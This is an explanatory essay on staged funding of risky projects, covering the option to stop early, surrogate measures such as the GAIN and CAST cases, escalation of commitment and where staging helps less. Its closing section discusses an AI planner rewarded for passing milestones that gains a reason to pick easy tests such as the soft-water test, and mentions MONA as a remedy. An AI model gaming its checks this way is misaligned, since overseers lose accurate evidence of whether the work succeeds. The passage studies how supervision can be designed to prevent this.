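The option to stop early can make a project worth starting even if funding it all at once would lose money on average. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, describe a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, so on average it loses $10. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of giving a good result, which would raise the project's chance of success to 10%. The investor drops the project after a bad result, but after a good one it is worth $890 on average, so the test is worth running if it costs less than 10% of that, or $89.

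The filter company can use the same reasoning to decide what to do first. If a $50,000 hard-water test would expose half of the membranes that will fail, it would save the $1 million laboratory cost 15% of the time. The average saving would be $150,000, three times the cost of the test.

Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, derived a general rule for projects that pay only at the end and that a funder can stop at any time. Let C be the expected cost of finishing, μ the expected benefit, and σ the standard deviation of the benefit. The funder should continue if

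C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ]

where Y follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the right-hand side is the average of those values of Y that are at least μ. When there is almost no uncertainty, this reduces to the ordinary rule that the benefit must exceed the cost. But if finishing would cost $10 million and σ is $20 million, the project is worth continuing even with an expected benefit of about −$10 million. A negative benefit means that the new technology would be worse than what it replaces, and the funder would find this out and stop before finishing.

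The rule assumes that uncertainty falls in proportion to the remaining cost. Roberts and Weitzman chose this assumption partly because it gives a neat formula, and they acknowledged that little was known about how uncertainty falls in real projects.

Venture capitalists, who invest in young companies, work in roughly this way, putting in a little money at first and more if the company does well. Kerr and colleagues examined a successful firm whose partners had scored each company when they first invested. The scores had a correlation of only 0.1 with the eventual returns. Like the grant panels, the partners had already rejected the companies they liked least, which lowers the correlation. Across American venture capital between 1985 and 2009, about 55% of funded startups ended at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of all gross returns.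 Investors who can't pick those few in advance can still do well if they find out early and cheaply which companies are failing.

### Early measures that stand in for late ones

Some stages end with a clear answer, such as whether a pilot production line runs, but others give only a hint about the result that matters. A surrogate is an early measure that stands in for a later one, as tumour size does for survival in cancer trials.

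*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measures into a prediction of the final result. The method needs an experiment that has run long enough to show a change's early effects, and older records that contain both the early measures and the final result. In the simplest version, the analyst uses the older records to estimate a weight for each early measure, then multiplies each early effect by its weight and adds the products.

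Suppose the filter company tests a new cartridge on some of its customers. After three months, these customers have, on average, reordered 0.4 more cartridges and made 0.05 more complaints than other customers. In the company's older records, each early reorder is associated with $5 more profit per customer over 18 months, and each complaint with $20 less. The predicted effect is 0.4 × $5 − 0.05 × $20, or a gain of $1 per customer over 18 months.

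The key assumption, called surrogacy, is that the change affects the final result only through the early measures. It would fail if the new cartridge cracked in month ten, because nothing in the first three months would reveal that. The method also assumes comparability: the early measures must predict the final result equally well in the experiment and in the older records. This might not hold if the older records came from kettle buyers and the experiment involved filter buyers.

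Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a programme that helped Californian welfare recipients find work in the 1980s. In Riverside county, a randomised trial compared 4,405 people in the programme with 1,040 who were not eligible for its additional services. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues withheld that result and tried to predict it from the early data, with weights taken from the records of 13,725 people in three other places.

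| Data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index's prediction for nine years |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| First year | 11.0 points | 4.7 points |
| First 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| First 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

After 18 months, the index was very close to the true effect of 6.4 points. Assuming that the early effect would last would have overestimated the true effect by more than 80%, because the programme's effect was large at first but faded. The older records showed how strongly early employment was usually related to later employment.

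The match is less reassuring than it looks, because one of the assumptions failed. With 18 months of data, Athey and colleagues detected no further effect of the programme once they accounted for the early measures, so surrogacy passed its test. Comparability failed because people in Riverside ended up with long-term employment about 1.1 points lower than people elsewhere with the same early records, a gap too large to put down to chance. Athey and colleagues could check this only because they had the nine-year results. Without the surrogacy assumption, the 18-month data were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise.

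More early data can improve long-term estimates. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) reanalysed GAIN with a related method, and its estimates moved closer to the truth when it added more quarters of data and when it used earnings and welfare payments as well as employment.

The method has also worked over 18 months, the filter plan's horizon. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to estimate how much a company's treatment of its customers changed their revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the estimates were indistinguishable from those based on the revenue the company eventually received. Early revenue was useful as an input to a forecast, but using customers' raw revenue from the first one to six months to choose whom to treat did not detectably improve on the company's existing policy. In both tests, the analysts had plenty of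 records from similar people, which a company with a new kind of product would lack.

### When early measures mislead

A surrogate can even improve while the outcome it stands for gets worse. After a heart attack, people with many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors in the 1980s gave them drugs that suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. It randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only if a drug had already suppressed their extra beats, so by the early measure the treatment had worked for all of them.

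After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (American College of Cardiology, 2010) concludes that suppressing mild or symptomless irregular heartbeats after a heart attack doesn't improve survival and can increase deaths.

Surrogacy had failed because the drugs affected survival in some way that the count of extra beats didn't capture. A surrogate index based on untreated patients would have predicted fewer deaths. An earlier stage, a pilot study of four drugs in 500 patients, hadn't exposed the problem either. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* notes that the pilot was too small to show whether any of the drugs affected deaths. The main trial's organisers limited the harm by counting deaths as the trial went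 along and stopping the two drugs early.

Regulators still rely on surrogates when waiting would also lead to deaths. The US Food and Drug Administration can give a cancer drug "accelerated approval" on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, and require later trials to confirm that it helps patients. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) reports that of 46 such approvals between 2013 and 2017, only 43% had shown a clinical benefit in those trials after more than five years, yet the agency had converted 63% to regular approval. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* adds that 22% had left the market and 15% were still in trials after a median of 6.3 years. A drug without a confirmed benefit may still work, but the agency's second decision doesn't always follow from the results of the later trials.

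### Carrying on after bad news

Staging saves the filter company an average of $4.38 million, but only if the company stops the project whenever a stage fails. If it carried on to the end in half of the cases where a stage failed, its average gain would fall from $2.78 million to about $0.6 million. If it carried on in more than 63% of those cases, it would lose money on average.

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more resources into a project when doing so is no longer rational. One cause is that people consider sunk costs, money they have already spent and can't recover. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* cites a review of more than 160 studies, which found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more.

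Carrying on with a disappointing project isn't always escalation, though. Suppose the filter's pilot line works, but the factory's cost has tripled to $18 million. Counting the $4 million already spent, the project now loses $2 million on average. The managing director should still build the factory, because the $4 million is gone either way, and a further $18 million buys a 50% chance of $40 million. Building it would be escalation only if the remaining cost exceeded the expected gain.

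Venture capitalists have the experience and incentives to end failing investments, but they still struggle to do it. Guler (2007), in *Throwing good money after bad*, studied why. According to a summary by a colleague in the newsletter Thought Sparks, expected returns fell as funding rounds went on, but investors became less likely to end an investment for poor performance. The survival of better companies to later rounds can't explain this, because expected returns were falling. In her thesis, *A study of decision making, capabilities and performance*, Guler found that venture capital firms didn't differ in how well they managed successful investments, but did differ in how well they ended failing ones, and that this difference predicted their long-term performance.

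Devigne, Manigart and Wright, in *Escalation of Commitment in Venture Capital Decision Making*, followed investments in 684 European technology companies. Domestic investors tended to keep funding failing companies, while foreign investors stopped, even when they worked through a local office. Devigne and colleagues suggest that foreign investors are less attached to the founders and face less pressure from local colleagues, and that committees with members abroad protect the local offices. However, investors were not randomly assigned to companies, and foreign investors tend to choose companies that are further along and easier to assess.

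Some investors knowingly put more money into bad investments. A venture capitalist who writes the blog AVC admitted in 2015 that his firm had made a few "outright bad" follow-on investments, mainly for the sake of its reputation with founders. The firm deliberately kept these investments small.

Drug companies decide after each phase of trials whether to go on to the next, more expensive one. *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine* argues that companies' search for an Alzheimer's treatment shows escalation. Several companies developed BACE inhibitors, which block an enzyme that helps produce amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. A third such drug entered the last phase of trials after two had shown no benefit, and a fourth entered after the third had failed. The article attributes this to organisational pressure to continue. But that judgment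 may reflect hindsight bias, and a successful Alzheimer's drug would be worth so much that even a small chance of success could justify another trial. Showing escalation would require the companies' own estimates from the time.

The managing director could reduce the risk by writing down, before each stage begins, what would make her stop, such as the factory's chances falling below 15%. She could also have someone new judge each stage. People give more favourable ratings to employees they were responsible for hiring, and a judge who approved the membrane may be just as generous to the pilot line.

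### Where staging helps less

Staging depends on holding money back, and some plans don't allow that. If the factory's machines took so long to deliver that the company had to pay the $6 million at the start, the average cost would rise to $9.1 million and the plan would lose $0.7 million, even if the company stopped at the first failure. Other steps do harm that no later decision can reverse, such as selling a membrane that leaks a chemical.

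Other plans can't be tested on a small scale. Kerr and colleagues point out that some ways of producing renewable energy have to be tried in a large plant to find out whether they are technically and economically sound. Venture capitalists invested heavily in biofuel and solar technology for a short time, learned this at some expense, and largely withdrew. In *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that the costs of experimenting can change which kinds of innovation startups pursue. A company that insists on cheap early tests will tend to fund plans that are easy to test and may pass over better ones.

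If a plan brings no benefit until it is complete, stopping becomes harder to justify as the end approaches. A half-built railway carries no passengers, so finishing it can be the right decision even after a huge overrun. A promoter who wants approval can take advantage of this by understating the cost until construction is well under way. The city may then end up with a railway it should never have started, even if every later judgement was correct.

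Good early results may also reveal little about the last stage. In medicine, phase II trials inform the decision to run a much larger phase III trial, but *Derisking Phase II Clinical Trials in Heart Failure* warns that they can't fully predict its outcome. Suppose the filter company's membrane and pilot line were certain to work and the launch had a 21% chance of succeeding. The plan's overall chance would be the same as before, but no early stage would give the company a reason to stop. It would spend the full $10 million every time and lose $1.6 million on average, as if it had committed everything at the start. The value of staging depends on how much of the uncertainty the cheap stages remove, so a plan with many milestones isn't necessarily well staged.

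Planners can also choose milestones that are easy to pass. If the planner can test the membrane in soft water, a membrane that clogs in hard water will pass. Suppose a third of the failed membranes, or one project in ten, get through this way. If the company discovers the problem on the pilot line, it wastes $3 million each time, or an average of $0.3 million per project. If it doesn't discover the problem until the launch, it wastes $9 million, or $0.9 million per project. Staging would still be worthwhile in either case, but the judge should choose the tests herself.

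### Between approving steps and rewarding results

Staged approval combines parts of process-based and outcome-based supervision. The judge approves each stage before it is carried out, after seeing the measured results of the earlier stages. When the planner is an AI, the safety of this method depends on whether those results are used only to inform the judge or also to reward the planner.

Rewarding the planner for passing each milestone is outcome-based supervision with a shorter horizon. The planner gets its first result in month seven instead of month eighteen, but it has a reason to prefer the soft-water test. Rewarding it for getting the next stage approved creates the same incentive.

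Under MONA, the hard-water result would still affect whether the company builds the pilot line, but it wouldn't change the planner's reward for earlier steps. The company would get most of the financial benefit of staging, but the planner would learn less from what happened.

The judge would also get more practice. A company that starts three of these projects a year would see about six stage results instead of three final ones, so the judge could find out sooner whether her forecasts are too optimistic. But only about one project a year would reach the factory, so she would get the least practice at judging the most expensive stage.
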